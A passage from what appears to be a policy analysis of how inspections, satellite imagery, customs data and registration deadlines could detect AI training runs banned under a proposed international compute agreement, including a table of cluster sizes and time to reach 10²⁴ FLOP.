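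Inspections can settle what the other evidence leaves open. Scher and colleagues argue that a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside, and they rate inspections as very useful for facilities as small as 100 H100-equivalents. An inspector can also look into things that images don't show, such as who uses a data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal this. But somebody first has to choose which site to inspect, so Baker and colleagues treat inspections as a supplement.

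Satellite monitoring can also indirectly help other methods find data centres that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data centre from satellites costs more and usually involves more people, any of whom might talk.

### When a run may finish first

A late correction to an emissions estimate is still useful, but finding a site after its training run has finished may be too late. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban in their draft, and propose a registration deadline for each size.

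| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time they could complete a banned run. The margin is somewhat better than this suggests, because these times assume that chips run at their full rated speed. At the 40 percent of rated speed that Parshall assumes for large runs, each run would take two and a half times as long.

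The deadlines don't help with a site that its operator never registers. No satellite search or customs comparison could find a site with 10,000 chips within a day or two, so inspectors would have to know about it already. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start gathering intelligence before the agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors can track every new chip once the agreement begins, they need to search only for what existed before it.

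A higher limit gives inspectors more time. Under the proposals that ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach the limit at full speed, or nearly ten months at 40 percent of that speed.

Developers also have a reason not to let runs go on too long, because later runs can overtake them. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in algorithms + growth in spending)

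Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At today's rates, hardware performance for its price grows 1.37-fold each year, algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and spending 3.5-fold. Their logarithms add up to about 2.7, which gives a limit of 4.5 months. An agreement that slowed all three could lower the sum to about 0.49 and extend the limit to two years. Restrictions on research would therefore make slow secret runs worthwhile again, which would also give inspectors more time.

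Several indicators are too slow to catch a training run that lasts 4.5 months. The search that Parshall tested on real meters flags a site only after its consumption has stayed high for six months, by which time the run would be over. Monthly customs totals arrive sooner, but they don't show a site's address. Construction gives the earliest warning, more than two years ahead at Google's Omaha site, but chips installed in an existing building would give no such warning.

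Random inspections depend less on the length of a run. An operator using 16-chip sites would need about 700 of them, instead of 131, to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 4.5 months. Inspectors would have less time but more sites to find, so they would need about the same number of visits a year.

Harack and colleagues argue that fast detection lets even impatient governments keep to an agreement, because a cheater has less time to benefit before the others respond. This deterrent is weaker once a model is finished, because shutting down the site does not delete copies that its operator has already moved elsewhere.
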